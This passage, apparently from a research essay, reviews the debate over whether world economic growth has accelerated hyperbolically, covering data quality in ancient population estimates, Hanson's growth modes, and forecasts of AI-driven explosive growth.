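The choice of measure came into dispute after Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, questioned whether growth had accelerated at all before the industrial era. His regressions gave every year the same weight. Christiano objected that the time until the next large acceleration is probably a small multiple of the economy's current doubling time, so a fair test should look a few doublings ahead. Another participant in the discussion attributed the disagreement to prior beliefs about timing, arguing that recent decades should get a lot of weight if one expects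 an acceleration every few doublings, but very little if one expects accelerations at intervals of a fixed number of years.

The strength of this evidence depends on how often we expect large accelerations, as two invented rates show. If they arrive at random, on average once every two doublings of output, the chance of seeing none in the three doublings since 1960 is about 22%, so their absence is real evidence against that rate. If they arrive on average once every 1,000 years, the chance of seeing none in 60 years is 94%, so their absence is almost no evidence against that rate.

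If we measure the rate of accelerations per year, the decades since 1960 count little against the trend, but we also lose most of the reason to expect another acceleration soon. If accelerations happen once every 1,000 years on average, the chance of one between now and 2100 is about 7%. If they happen once every two doublings of the economy, and the economy grows 3% a year in the meantime, the chance is about 80%, before we lower it to account for the lack of an acceleration since 1960.

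Whether to measure the past sixty years in years or in doublings of the economy depends on what causes growth to accelerate. Years make sense if the causes, such as changes in climate or chance political events, have little to do with the economy's size. In a hyperbolic process, a larger economy grows faster, so the number of doublings matters. Defenders of the hyperbolic trend therefore can't dismiss the past sixty years as a short time.

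Christiano accepted much of this. He listed the recent stagnation among the main quantitative evidence against continuous acceleration, and said that decades of stagnation should make us think it more likely to continue. He still considered renewed acceleration the single most likely outcome. In the same discussion of Garfinkel's essay, Roodman wrote that growth may have accelerated in separate episodes, and that he gave significant weight to the possibility that all of them are in the past. He also thought Garfinkel focused too much on whether B equals 1, since any value above zero is enough for growth to keep accelerating.

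Davidson compared the recent period with earlier ones in which growth failed to accelerate. The table converts his figures into doublings.

| Period without acceleration | Length | Increase in output | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| World, 200 BCE–1000 CE | 1,200 years | 1.7 times | 0.8 |
| World, 1200–1400 | 200 years | none | 0 |
| World, 1970–2020 | 50 years | 5.4 times | 2.4 |
| Leading economies, since about 1900 | 120 years | 10 to 15 times | 3.3 to 3.9 |

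Growth accelerated after both earlier pauses, which might suggest that it will do so again. But measured in doublings, the present pause is already three times as long as the longer of those two. Davidson thinks the length in years also matters, because how long a plague or a bad ruler lasts doesn't depend on the size of the economy. He concludes that the recent pause probably has a systematic cause, although he calls this evidence weak.

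### Reasons to discount the 2043 forecast

In the median simulation, output becomes infinite in 2047. Davidson asked when growth would first exceed 30% a year, his threshold for explosive growth. Roodman's model gives a 50% chance that this happens by 2043, with an 80% range from 2034 to 2065. Davidson thinks these dates are too early, even for someone who looks only at past growth and ignores its causes.

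He mainly objects that the model starts from the wrong growth rate. Its median for 2020 is 7%, compared with actual growth of about 3.5% a year over the previous two decades. The model treats slow growth as chance, with no effect on the following year, so its growth rate returns to the curve at once. In reality, slow periods tend to persist.

This changes the forecast a lot, because a hyperbola takes longer to reach infinity when current growth is slower. With B at 0.55, growth of 6.5% in 2019 puts that point 28 years away, in 2047, while growth of 3.5% puts it 52 years away, in 2071. The first increases in the growth rate take up most of the remaining time, and the model skips the slowest of them by starting at 6.5%.

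Davidson built an alternative model that starts from the actual current growth rate. It splits history into periods in which GWP grew by a factor of 1.6, calculates the average growth rate in each, and divides each rate by the one before to get a list of multipliers. If growth rose from 2% in one period to 3% in the next, the multiplier is 1.5. To project the future, the model draws a multiplier at random from the list, applies it to the current growth rate, calculates how long GWP takes to grow by another factor of 1.6, and repeats. Historically, the growth rate rose by about 40% each time GWP doubled, so the model still predicts acceleration.

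The median date for 30% growth in this model is 2082, with an 80% range from 2035 to 2870. Davidson also wanted older data to count for less, since the causes of growth may have changed. In his preferred version, an observation from 1820 has about half the weight of one from 2000, and an observation from 3000 BCE has about a quarter. This moves the median to 2093, with a 10% chance of 30% growth by 2036 and a 15% chance that it never happens. He thinks this model probably overcorrects, because it treats the present growth rate as entirely normal and doesn't allow for a return to the longer trend.

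The forecast also depends on how far back the data go. When Davidson refitted Roodman's model to shorter series, the chance of explosive growth by 2100 stayed above 50% for data starting in 1300 or earlier, but not for data starting in 1600. Models of this general type, when fitted only to data from 1950 onwards, typically imply that growth will slow and output will level off. The forecast of an acceleration this century therefore relies on the older data.

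Even the later dates are based on the assumption that output and growth are still related as they were before the demographic transition. Davidson believes that this has not been true in rich countries since about 1880. He suggests that people who expect AI to begin raising growth only in thirty years should delay the median by about thirty years, from 2082 to around 2110. Roodman's model contains no information about AI, so it can't be used to estimate when AI will be able to raise growth.

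### Steady growth, explosive growth or ignorance

Davidson's report sets out three readings of economic history. On the "standard story", output per person in the leading economies will keep rising by about 2% a year, as it has since 1900, or perhaps more slowly as population growth declines. On the "explosive growth story", the acceleration of the past 10,000 years will resume and take growth to 30% a year by 2100. On the "ignorance story", nobody understands the causes of past growth well enough to be confident in either forecast. Growth has risen greatly before for unclear reasons, so it may do so again.

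Most economists accept the standard story. In the largest expert survey that Davidson found, the average forecast for growth in world output per person up to 2100 was 2.1% a year, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. Every expert was at least 90% confident that average growth would stay below 5%. But the survey gave them growth rates only for 1900–2000 and did not mention advanced AI or the longer acceleration. Some statistical models imply that explosive growth is even less likely, placing it more than 25 standard deviations from the average. But these models assume that growth fluctuates around a constant rate, so they cannot test whether that rate might change.

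The ignorance story requires the fewest assumptions. It is compatible with a smooth acceleration interrupted by bad luck, and with the economist Robin Hanson's view that growth has risen in a few separate jumps. Under this story, the period since 1960 makes another acceleration less likely but doesn't rule it out. Davidson finds the story reasonable but prefers an account in which population growth and technological progress sped each other up until the demographic transition.

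He assigns probabilities to four outcomes for growth in world output per person over the rest of the century, not to the three stories.

| Growth in world output per person | Davidson's probability |
|---|---|
| Above 30% a year for more than ten years, starting before 2100 | about 30% |
| Never explosive, but above 5% a year for more than 20 years, starting before 2100 | about 8% |
| Average of 1.5% to 5% a year | about 25% |
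| Average below 1.5% a year | about 40% |

The figures sum to slightly more than 100% because of rounding. Davidson warned that they are unstable, and that on a different day his probability of explosive growth might be as low as 15% or as high as 60%. He considers slower growth than today's the most likely outcome, which differs from both continued acceleration and steady 2% growth.

### Extending a curve or relying on a mechanism

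Davidson's 30% probability of explosive growth depends very little on Roodman's curve. He gave a 45% chance that by 2080 AI will be able to do any job that a person can do remotely, and a 60% chance that such AI would lead to explosive growth. Multiplying the two gives 27%. He put the chance of explosive growth without such AI at 2%, which adds about one percentage point.

The past sixty years count against forecasts that simply extend the curve, because those forecasts assume that the growth rate will keep rising with the size of the economy. It has not done so since 1960, and each further decade of steady growth is more evidence against that assumption. Davidson's forecast depends instead on AI workers restoring the feedback that falling fertility broke, so if he is right, we should expect steady growth until they do.

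Roodman illustrates the mechanism with an economy that starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, investment doubles all four. Doubling labour, capital and skills alone would double output. Technology has also doubled, and everyone can use it at once, so output quadruples. The next generation can invest four times as much, which raises each input from two units to six and multiplies output by nine. Growth accelerates because each round of investment is larger relative to the stock it adds to.

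If technology and labour instead grow at rates that do not depend on output, as in the standard Solow growth model, growth settles at a steady rate. Roodman shows that when every input depends on output, steady growth almost never occurs. He concludes that economic theory explains acceleration more easily than it explains the steady growth of the past two centuries. Population growth is a natural candidate for the outside force that keeps growth steady, but he notes that US population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s while output per person kept growing at much the same pace. He is therefore reluctant to rule out that the steady period is temporary.

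If the defence based on a mechanism allows for both acceleration before the demographic transition and its absence afterwards, the growth record can do little to confirm it. Other evidence has to show that population drove the earlier acceleration, that lower fertility ended it, and that AI could take the place of the missing people.

Davidson therefore thinks the weight of the recent record depends on what a person already believes about its cause. People who accept the demographic explanation have little reason to change their forecasts, but those who are unsure should lower their estimate of the chance that acceleration will return. He does not consider the evidence decisive even for the second group, because decades this slow were not especially improbable under Roodman's model.

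## Are estimates of ancient population and output good enough to show a trend?

If a growing population drove the old acceleration, figures for the centuries before 1800 should show it. For most of that time, nobody measured the world's population or output. Ancient China and Rome held censuses, but modern ones began only in the late eighteenth century and became widespread in the nineteenth. For earlier periods, scholars have estimated population by working back from later counts or reasoning from how people probably lived. Some have filled the remaining gaps by assuming how population grows, which is what Kremer and Roodman wanted to test.

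### Output before 1800 is mostly population

Researchers estimate most output before 1800 by multiplying population by an income per person close to subsistence. Roodman explained in an article for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy that he took his figure for that income, $400 a year, from Maddison. The economist Brad DeLong's output series, which AI Impacts used, also combines population estimates with what AI Impacts calls "crude estimates" of income per person.

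The long series for population and output are therefore not independent. If an estimate of ancient population is 50% too high, the output estimate is about 50% too high too. For the period before 1800, Kremer's result for population and Roodman's for GWP rest largely on the same evidence. Because the method treats living standards as nearly constant, it also misses most real changes in them.

### The sources of Kremer's figures

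Kremer compiled his population series mainly from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, according to What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023). He added United Nations figures for 1920 onwards and, for dates before 10,000 BCE, several estimates Edward Deevey published in 1960. The same document describes several other well-known series, including Maddison's, as essentially recombinations of six sets of estimates.

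The table shows the growth rates implied by Kremer's figures, most of which appear in the data file for Jones (1999), in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?*

| Period | Population at start and end (millions) | Growth (% a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000–5000 BCE | 4 to 5 | 0.004 |
| 5000–1000 BCE | 5 to 50 | 0.06 |
| 1000–200 BCE | 50 to 150 | 0.14 |
| 200 BCE–600 CE | 150 to 200 | 0.04 |
| 600–1200 | 200 to 360 | 0.10 |
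| 1200–1500 | 360 to 425 | 0.06 |
| 1500–1750 | 425 to 720 | 0.21 |

Growth speeds up until 200 BCE, slows sharply, and does not clearly exceed its earlier peak until after 1500. Very little evidence supports the early acceleration. Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* traces Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE to "a single speculative paragraph" in a decades-old book. That paragraph is the source for the first two rows of the table and most of the third.

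Deevey's figures for earlier periods are no more reliable, and he later called his own treatment of the subject "not very professional". Birchenall (2007), in *Population and Technology*, explains that Deevey assumed people occupied an ever larger area over the past million years and lived more densely within it. Multiplying a rising area by a rising density makes the total grow faster than either, and Birchenall argues that this built acceleration into the series. The assumptions are also doubtful. Hunter-gatherer groups often died out and others later resettled their land, so a wider range of sites does not necessarily mean that the occupied area grew steadily. Evidence from recent hunter-gatherers suggests that density fell when people moved into temperate regions, because tropical forests and grasslands offered more food.

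Deevey's numbers matter less to Kremer's main result than to the claim that growth was already accelerating before farming, since Kremer got a similar coefficient when he left out all data from before 200 BCE.

### How McEvedy and Jones made their estimates

*Atlas of World Population History* (McEvedy and Jones, 1978) estimates population for the whole world, mostly country by country. McEvedy was a psychiatrist who wrote historical atlases for general readers. He and Jones were open about their methods: "we haven't just pulled the figures out of the sky. Well, not often."

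The Yale economist Timothy Guinnane points out in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World* (2021) that McEvedy and Jones's atlas often gives estimates for periods for which they admit to having almost no evidence. They wrote that they had no basis for calculating the population of north-west Africa before the nineteenth century, yet they published figures for it. For Burma, they cited a count of houses in 1783 and colonial censuses from 1871 onwards, but their estimates start in 400 BCE.

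Working backwards from a census can produce good estimates if the records exist. The historians Wrigley and Schofield estimated England's population for each year back to 1541 by starting from the 1841 census, subtracting births, adding back deaths and adjusting for migration. Most of the world has no such records of births and deaths. McEvedy and Jones seem to have filled the gaps by choosing round growth rates and by copying one country's growth to others they considered similar. About 35% of the countries in their atlas have exactly the same percentage growth between year 1 and year 1000, and Afghanistan has half of Iran's population at every date before 1900.

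They also inferred population from their view of the economy. For medieval Poland, they relied on general ideas about likely population density. Guinnane objects that they claimed no special knowledge of these economies or of how many people each could support.

McEvedy and Jones also rounded their estimates. They rounded populations below a million to the nearest 100,000, those between one and ten million to the nearest 250,000, and those above 100 million to the nearest five million. Their figures show Portugal's population growing by 39% in the fifteenth century, but with rounding alone, the true increase could have been anywhere from about 20% to 60%.

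Economists often tolerate random errors in an explanatory variable because such errors usually pull its estimated effect towards zero, so a positive estimate is probably too small. This holds only if the errors are unrelated to the true value. McEvedy and Jones rounded large populations more coarsely than small ones, so the errors in their data depend on population size. Guinnane warns that the resulting bias could go in either direction.

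His criticism applies most strongly to studies that compare countries. He reran a well-known study of whether the potato increased population in the Old World, and the effect lost statistical significance once he dropped the African countries whose figures came from splitting up regional totals. Kremer used world totals, in which some national errors cancel out. But errors from a shared assumption do not cancel, and even rounding the world totals affects growth rates over short periods. Kremer's series rises from 190 million in 400 CE to 200 million in 600 CE, or 0.026% a year. If rounding made each figure up to 2.5 million too high or too low, the true rate could be anywhere from 0.013% to 0.038%.

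### Testing a growth model on assumed growth

McEvedy and Jones defended their low population estimate for year 1 partly by saying that it sat better on an "exponentially rising curve". The demographers Caldwell and Schindlmayr, whom Guinnane quotes, called this "a dangerous circularity". If someone picks population figures because they lie on a certain curve, a researcher who later fits a curve to them will recover the original assumption.

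The circularity can bias estimates of the growth exponent B in either direction. Guinnane reads McEvedy and Jones as believing that population grew at a constant rate until the late Middle Ages. Figures chosen to match that belief would push B towards zero and could hide a real acceleration, while Deevey's assumptions would push B above zero. The figures are therefore weak evidence either for or against hyperbolic growth.

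Using population to measure economic progress can also be circular. Maddison preferred the atlas's figures for Africa to older ones because McEvedy and Jones "assumed a more dynamic growth process". Neither he nor they had independent evidence about the African economy. If compilers estimate a larger population for a region because they think its economy was advancing, a correlation between its population and its technology partly reflects that assumption.

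Estimates by different scholars agree quite well, but this is weak evidence that they are right, because some of them draw on others. DeLong (1998) plotted several together and warned that their closeness did not show they were correct. McEvedy and Jones wanted the totals in their atlas to be consistent with earlier ones, and Maddison then used the atlas "extensively" for the period before 1500. He revised some of its figures, for example doubling the one for Peru's population in the year 1000. HYDE, a database of past population and land use, also draws on the atlas.

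The series are probably also too smooth. Birchenall notes that in both the atlas and Kremer's table, world population falls only once, after the Black Death, whereas genetic and archaeological evidence suggests large swings. Leaving out setbacks makes history look more regular than it was, and any fitted curve look more precise.

### Regressions that stop before the industrial era

Garfinkel tested whether the trend appears in the premodern figures on their own. He fitted the basic growth equation to population data from 10,000 BCE to 1700. The 95% range for B ran from about −0.2 to 0.5, which includes exponential growth (B = 0) and moderate hyperbolic growth but excludes Kremer's value of 1.

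He then extended the data one date at a time, and B did not become significantly greater than zero until the data reached about 1750. When he gave longer intervals more weight, B was significantly positive for most of the period, but this depended mainly on the very slow growth recorded between 10,000 and 5000 BCE. Without that observation, B again stayed insignificant until around the industrial revolution.

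Birchenall had found much the same in Kremer's data. Hyperbolic growth fits the data up to 200 BCE, and if that trend had continued, the world would have reached its present population by about the year 1000. With data up to 1500, he found no sign of hyperbolic growth, and the fitted curve gives fewer than a billion people in 2000. These two analyses use essentially the same figures, so they do not independently confirm each other.

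Including the industrial era produces a positive B, but Garfinkel points out that this would happen even without a long acceleration. Suppose population did not grow before 1700 and then grew at a steady 2% a year. Population and its growth rate would both be higher after 1700, so a regression would give a positive B even though the growth rate had changed only once. Kremer's result for the whole period is therefore consistent with either a long acceleration or a single jump. Garfinkel leans towards a single transition, but he says his regressions had little effect on his view because he regards many of the data points as close to "armchair guesses".

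### Whether to test for B = 1 or B above zero

Garfinkel's essay defined the hypothesis as a growth rate roughly proportional to the size of the economy, which means a B of 1. Roodman replied that this was the wrong test for the question in the essay's title, because growth accelerates whenever B is above zero, and he had estimated B at 0.55. He suggested that asking whether B equals 1 instead tests whether Kremer (1993) was wrong.

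Garfinkel accepted the criticism. He had started by testing whether B was 1 and had only partly switched to testing whether it was above 0. He kept testing for 1 in the archaeological graphs because noisy evidence can sometimes distinguish a B of 1 from a B of 0 but is unlikely to distinguish 0.3 from 0.

In Kremer's figures, population rose about 106-fold between 10,000 BCE and 1500. Its growth rate should therefore also have risen 106-fold if B is 1, about tenfold if B is 0.5, and only about two and a half times if B is 0.2. Errors in the early figures could easily hide an increase as small as the last. Garfinkel's failure to rule out a B of zero is thus a reason to doubt that the data show acceleration, but it isn't good evidence that growth was exponential.

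Forecasts still depend heavily on the size of B. If output is growing 3% a year, the curve reaches infinity in 33 years with B at 1, about 60 years with B at 0.55, and 167 years with B at 0.2. A small positive B would support the idea of a feedback loop but give little reason to expect explosive growth this century.

Roodman also objected that Garfinkel had not specified how far, and in what way, growth could depart from each model by chance. Without such limits, a researcher can fit any curve and call the gaps noise. If a fitted curve flattens after 1950 while population keeps rising, all the later errors have the same sign, which suggests that the curve has the wrong shape. Roodman credited Kremer with checking for such patterns. Garfinkel agreed that his regressions treated chance more simply than Roodman's model did and might give different results with a better treatment. Roodman conceded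 that with data this bad, advanced mathematics might not reveal more than an informal argument.

### Christiano's arithmetic

Christiano thought regressions on many short intervals were a poor way to use such noisy figures. In the comments on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, he proposed comparing growth over periods as long and as far apart as possible.

Suppose population grew fivefold between year 0 and 1700. If it had grown at the same rate for the previous 10,000 years, it would have multiplied by 5^(10,000 ÷ 1,700), or about 13,000, over that period. With 170 million people alive in year 1, that implies a world population of about 13,000 in 10,000 BCE. Estimates for that date are uncertain, but they are not 300 times too high. Growth must therefore have been slower before year 0 than after it.

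The result depends heavily on the assumed growth after year 0, because the calculation raises it to a high power. It also depends on the end date, because by 1700 crops from the Americas such as maize and potatoes had begun to raise population in Europe and China, which Garfinkel considers a one-off event. Christiano agreed that a test for acceleration between the agricultural and industrial revolutions should stop by 1500. He calculated that if population only doubled between year 0 and 1500, the same method gives growth of 2^(10,000 ÷ 1,500), or roughly 100-fold, over the earlier period, which he found much more plausible.

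The table adds two cases that use Kremer's figures. In the last row, the population in year 1 is half of Kremer's figure for 1500.

| Growth after year 1 | Population in year 1 | Implied growth over the previous 10,000 years | Implied population in 10,000 BCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times by 1700 (Christiano) | 170 million | 13,000 times | 13,000 |
| 4.2 times by 1750 (Kremer) | 170 million | 3,800 times | 44,000 |
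| 2.5 times by 1500 (Kremer) | 170 million | 450 times | 380,000 |
| 2 times by 1500 (Christiano) | 212 million | 100 times | 2.1 million |

Kremer's estimate for 10,000 BCE is 4 million people, so his figures still imply some acceleration even if the comparison stops in 1500. But this depends on the estimate for year 1. If 231 million people were alive then, about a third more than the estimated 170 million, average growth was the same before and after year 1. McEvedy and Jones defended the year 1 estimate by how well it fitted a curve. Christiano thought it could easily be wrong by a factor of two, and he provisionally accepted Garfinkel's view that the data from year 1 to 1500 are mostly unreliable.

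Garfinkel still preferred a regression that allows for both exponential and hyperbolic growth. Population fluctuated widely, so one period of faster growth might be due to chance even if the figures were accurate.

### Radiocarbon dates

Archaeologists have tried to estimate past populations without using the old compilations. They collect radiocarbon dates for human remains, charcoal and other traces of settlement in a region, then count how many fall in each period. More dates from a period should mean that more people lived then. The method gives relative changes in population rather than the number of people.

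The researchers have to correct for lost evidence, because older deposits have had more time to decay or wash away. If a fixed share of the deposits disappears every century, a population of constant size will leave a record that appears to grow exponentially. An error in the correction therefore directly distorts the estimated growth rate.

Garfinkel collected regional studies of this type. Most of their graphs show sudden, large increases in population, which the researchers often link to the start of intensive farming. Population then often levels off or declines. Over the few thousand years around each surge, average growth was about as fast as in standard estimates for years 1 to 1500. If that is right, growth in the later period may not have been unusually fast, which is at least weak evidence against a B of 1. Roodman called this his favourite part of the essay because it suggests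 farming brought separate accelerations in different regions.

Christiano doubted that the method can track changes in growth while people were changing how they lived. Farmers may leave more durable rubbish than foragers, for example, so the number of deposits can jump even if population does not. He also suspected that researchers had dated "intensive agriculture" by finding where their graphs started to rise. In most cases the region already had some farming, and he saw no explanation for why growth took off when it did. When he fitted models of continuous growth with random shocks, the simulations often produced similar bursts.

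Garfinkel conceded that he might have drawn the link to farming partly because he had already seen the data, and he put the chance that the radiocarbon data are useless for this question at about one in three. He had read the published graphs without running statistical tests on the data behind them. Another researcher, Alex Lintz, was working on a more rigorous analysis at the time.

Better evidence can narrow the range of estimates but still leave it wide. Early twentieth-century estimates of the population of North America north of Mexico before European contact ran from 1.2 million to 18 million, according to work Guinnane cites. Later research reduced the top of the range to 6.1 million, which is still about five times the lowest estimate.

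### Genetic diversity

DNA from living people also carries information about past populations. Mutations create genetic differences, and chance removes them more quickly in small populations than in large ones. In a simple model with random mating and a constant population,

genetic diversity ≈ 2 × mutation rate × N

where N is the effective population size. This is the size of an idealised population that would have the same amount of diversity as the real one. It can be very different from the number of people alive. Lascoux (2020), in *Further questions on the meaning of effective population size*, describes its relationship to a headcount as "complex and often distant".

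When population changes over time, the effective size is a kind of average that gives most weight to the smallest generations, so a single crash can hide a long period of large numbers. If 1,000 people are alive in one generation and 100,000 in each of the next nine, the ordinary average is about 90,000, but the effective size is only about 9,200. One commenter on Garfinkel's essay gave an example in which population and effective size move in opposite directions. A tribe with better farming wipes out a distant tribe and takes its land. The total number of people rises, but genetic diversity falls, and effective size falls with it. Garfinkel had hoped to use growth in effective size as a rough guide to population growth, but agreed that it probably can't be used that way.

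Birchenall used genetic data to compare regions instead. The studies he cites imply that before farming, sub-Saharan Africa had 73% of the combined effective population of Africa, Europe and East Asia, with 18% in Europe and 9% in East Asia. Yet farming began in the Near East and China before Africa. If larger populations produce more inventions, as in Kremer's model, one might have expected farming to begin in Africa first.

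Africa's greater genetic diversity may partly reflect the age of its population, because older populations have had more time to accumulate mutations. Birchenall acknowledges that current methods cannot fully separate age from size. Groups outside Africa may also have died out and been replaced more often, which would lower their effective population size without lowering the average number of people alive. Even if Africa had more people, its climate and its wild plants and animals could explain why farming started later there. Genetic data are therefore poor evidence about whether growth accelerated, and only weak evidence against Kremer's explanation.

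### The part of the trend that survives large errors

The rise in growth after 1500 is much easier to establish than any acceleration before it. On Kremer's figures, population grew by an average of 0.041% a year from 10,000 BCE to 1500. If the starting population had been one million instead of four million, the average would still be only 0.053%, because the error is spread over 11,500 years. Both rates are far below the 0.21% a year from 1500 to 1750, and growth was faster still in the nineteenth century. Garfinkel does not dispute this increase, but he does dispute that it continued an earlier trend.

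Christiano estimated that changes between 10,000 BCE and 1500 make up only about a sixth of the evidence on long-run acceleration. Discarding the figures from year 1 to 1500 removes one sign of acceleration, but also one of the main objections to it, that growth in those centuries was slower than a smooth hyperbola implies. He concluded that losing these figures should make everyone less certain without moving them far towards either side.

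The quality of the data matters most to AI forecasts that extend Roodman's curve. In Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, Holden Karnofsky accepted that clear evidence against past acceleration would undermine that projection. He argued that the theoretical case for AI-driven growth would lose some support but would remain, because it follows from standard growth models rather than from ancient population figures.

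## Was history one accelerating process or a few separate jumps?

Growth was certainly faster after 1500 than before, but the growth rate could have risen gradually or in a few jumps. If it jumped, history consists of growth modes, which are long periods of roughly constant exponential growth. The steady growth since 1960 breaks a hyperbolic trend but is normal within a growth mode.

### Hanson's growth modes

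In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), Hanson fitted this idea to estimates of world output over two million years. He revised the results in 2000. Most of the estimates came from DeLong. Hanson replaced Deevey's prehistoric populations with newer figures of 10,000 people around 2 million BCE and half a million around 750,000 BCE.

His preferred version combines an old mode, x, with a new one, y:

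output = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

Both x and y grow exponentially, but y grows much faster. The constant a controls how abruptly the new mode takes over. When a is 1, the two add up. A higher value makes the switch sharper, as one might expect if farmers and hunters compete for the same land. When a is close to 0, the modes complement each other and the change is slow. The fitted value of a was 2.4 for the move to farming and 0.094 for the move to industry.

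| Mode | Doubling time | Began to dominate | Doublings of output it added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | more than 9.2 |

The farming economy grew about 250 times as fast as the hunting economy, and the industrial economy about 145 times as fast as the farming one. Hanson's model dates industry to 2020, which looks far too late, because the transition in the model is slow. World output in his series was doubling roughly every 15 years when he wrote, and in the model that pace is a blend of the farming and industrial rates.

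Hanson reports an average error of 1.7% for his growth-modes model and 10% for the best-fitting hyperbola, which reaches infinity in 2004. His model has an advantage in this comparison because it has eight adjustable constants, while a simple hyperbola has at most three. Nobody can tell whether growth was constant during the two million years of the hunting mode, because there are only two estimates from before 10,000 BCE.

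Birchenall describes a similar pattern in population alone. Three constant growth rates fit the usual estimates "remarkably" well: 0.0004% a year until 10,000 years ago, 0.05% from then until 300 years ago, and 0.7% since. At these rates, the population would double about every 170,000, 1,400 and 100 years, respectively. But the last rate is an average over a period in which the growth rate more than quadrupled and then fell.

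*Hyperbolic Growth of the World Population in the Past 12,000 Years* (2015) divides the record differently, into three stretches of hyperbolic growth (10,000–500 BCE, 500–1200 and 1400–1950), each followed by a transition. On that reading, the slowdown since 1950 is the third such interruption. The data are so rough that a researcher can make several quite different histories fit by choosing where to put the breaks.

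### Steady growth since 1960

The simplest version of the growth-mode view fits the recent record better than a hyperbola does. Once a mode dominates, the economy grows at a constant rate however large it becomes, so three doublings without acceleration are not surprising. The economy doubled between seven and nine times in each of the hunting and farming modes. If jumps arrive at random, about once every eight doublings, the chance of seeing none in three doublings is 69%, compared with 22% under the earlier assumption of one acceleration every two doublings.

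Hanson's preferred model does less well. In a comment on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Christiano pointed out that this model would not have predicted the recent slowdown either. If the world was only halfway through its transition to industry in 2020, growth should have been rising towards one doubling every 6.3 years, or about 12% a year. Hanson also fitted a simpler model that adds together four exponential modes. The last mode doubles every 15 years and has dominated since 1903. The table shows the growth rates implied by his fitted constants.

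| | 1960 | 2020 | 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson's preferred model | 4.0% | 5.7% | 8.0% |
| Sum of four modes | 4.3% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| Actual world growth | 4.9% (1950–1973) | 3.7% (2000–2019) | |

The actual figures are not strictly comparable with the others. DeLong multiplied the rise in output per person since 1800 by four, a "somewhat arbitrary" factor meant to reflect new kinds of goods. Spread evenly over two centuries, this adds about 0.7 percentage points a year. The adjustment raises both actual rates, but the second is lower than the first with or without it.

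The sum of four modes comes closer to steady growth, but it needs an extra mode with a doubling time of 58 years, which dominates from 1730 to 1903. Hanson found this mode hard to interpret and suspected that it was there only because a simple sum cannot otherwise produce a slow enough transition from farming to industry. The record since 1960 therefore supports the general idea of growth modes more than Hanson's preferred version of it.

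### Forecasting the next mode

To forecast another jump, Hanson assumed that future transitions will resemble past ones in how much the economy grows beforehand and how much faster it grows afterward. The industrial economy grew about 145 times as fast as the farming economy. Another speedup of that size would shorten the doubling time from 6.3 years to 2.3 weeks. A speedup as large as the one from hunting to farming would shorten it to 1.3 weeks.

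For a third sample, he went back before human history. The largest animal brains had doubled in size about every 34 million years since the Cambrian explosion some 550 million years ago, when large numbers of animals first appear in the fossil record. Comparing that pace with the hunting mode gives a doubling time of 2.1 weeks. An economy that doubled every 2.3 weeks would grow more than six-million-fold in a year.

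The agreement between these three figures depends on the choice of model. When growth is modeled as a sum of four modes, the same method gives doubling times for the next mode of about three weeks, five weeks, one year and four years. The slowest of these means growth of about 19% a year, below the 30% threshold for explosive growth. *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson 1998), an email announcing an early version of the work, gave a range of one month to four years. In the final abstract, Hanson puts the doubling time in days but says the record only "weakly suggests" such a mode within the next century.

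The timing is even less certain. If industry had added only as many doublings as farming or hunting, the next jump would have come in 1976 or 1996 under the preferred model. Hanson then counted doublings of the industrial mode itself after it becomes dominant, which moves the dates to 2067 and 2075. He also refitted both models to data up to 1900 and compared their forecasts for the twentieth century with the actual 37-fold increase in output. The sum of four modes forecast a 35-fold increase. The preferred model forecast only a 22-fold increase, mainly because it put industry's takeover around 2060, although its estimate of the new doubling time was almost right.

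Hanson's forecast resembles a hyperbolic one because the jumps roughly follow a hyperbola. Output doubled 8.9 times under hunting, and the growth rate then doubled 7.9 times in the move to farming. Output doubled another 7.6 times under farming, and the growth rate doubled 7.2 times in the move to industry. The growth exponent from one mode to the next is therefore about 0.9. If the pattern continued, each mode would last less than 1% as long as the one before, and infinitely many modes would fit into a finite time. In a comment on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Roodman observed that Hanson's reasoning leads back to a singularity if one follows it past the next jump.

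Hanson thought it unreasonable to expect an endless series of modes. He expected physical limits to stop growth within a few decades of the next transition. Even with a "slow" doubling time of two years, the next mode would complete twenty doublings in forty years, more than any earlier mode did.

### The Industrial Revolution as a one-off change

Garfinkel also leans towards jumps, but without Hanson's regular pattern. He suspects that growth before the Industrial Revolution was irregular, with a rough upper limit on its speed. In an addendum to *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, he argues that some barrier then fell or some new feedback began, which changed how growth worked and moved economies fairly quickly from slow to fast growth.

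He finds it telling that this happened in Britain. Kremer's explanation emphasises the number of potential inventors, but China had roughly 30 times as many people as Britain and, in the usual view, comparable technology. Historians generally think that China made negligible technological progress while British inventors produced far more than their share of the key innovations. Birchenall argues more broadly that stone tools, farming and industry each took off in a different part of the world, and not necessarily in the most populous or advanced part.

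Modern countries also grow at very different rates for reasons unrelated to population. South Korea may have grown about ten times as fast as North Korea for much of its history, although the two had much in common. Garfinkel infers that bad institutions can hold growth down for decades and that growth can surge once they change. Every country may have faced such barriers before 1800.

He adds that the sources of growth seem to have changed. Between 200 and 1800, much of China's growth came from new crops, land reclamation and markets that worked better. Farmers planted early-ripening rice from Champa, in what is now Vietnam, and later maize and potatoes from the Americas. Machines and organised research played little part. Almost all energy came from plants, which people ate, fed to animals or burned, and this loosely limited energy use per person until fossil fuels removed the limit.

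Garfinkel says that most prominent economic historians favour some version of this account, though they disagree about what caused the change. *What if they gave an Industrial Revolution and nobody came?* contrasts two of the best-known explanations. Joel Mokyr emphasises the supply of innovation, such as scientific knowledge and skilled craftsmen, while Robert Allen emphasises demand for it. *Random thoughts on critiques of Allen’s theory of the Industrial Revolution*, by the economic history blogger Pseudoerasmus (2016), summarises Allen's argument that wages in England were high compared with the cost of energy and capital, so labour-saving machines paid for themselves there first. Many of the early machines were not technically difficult, so it is puzzling that nobody had built them sooner.

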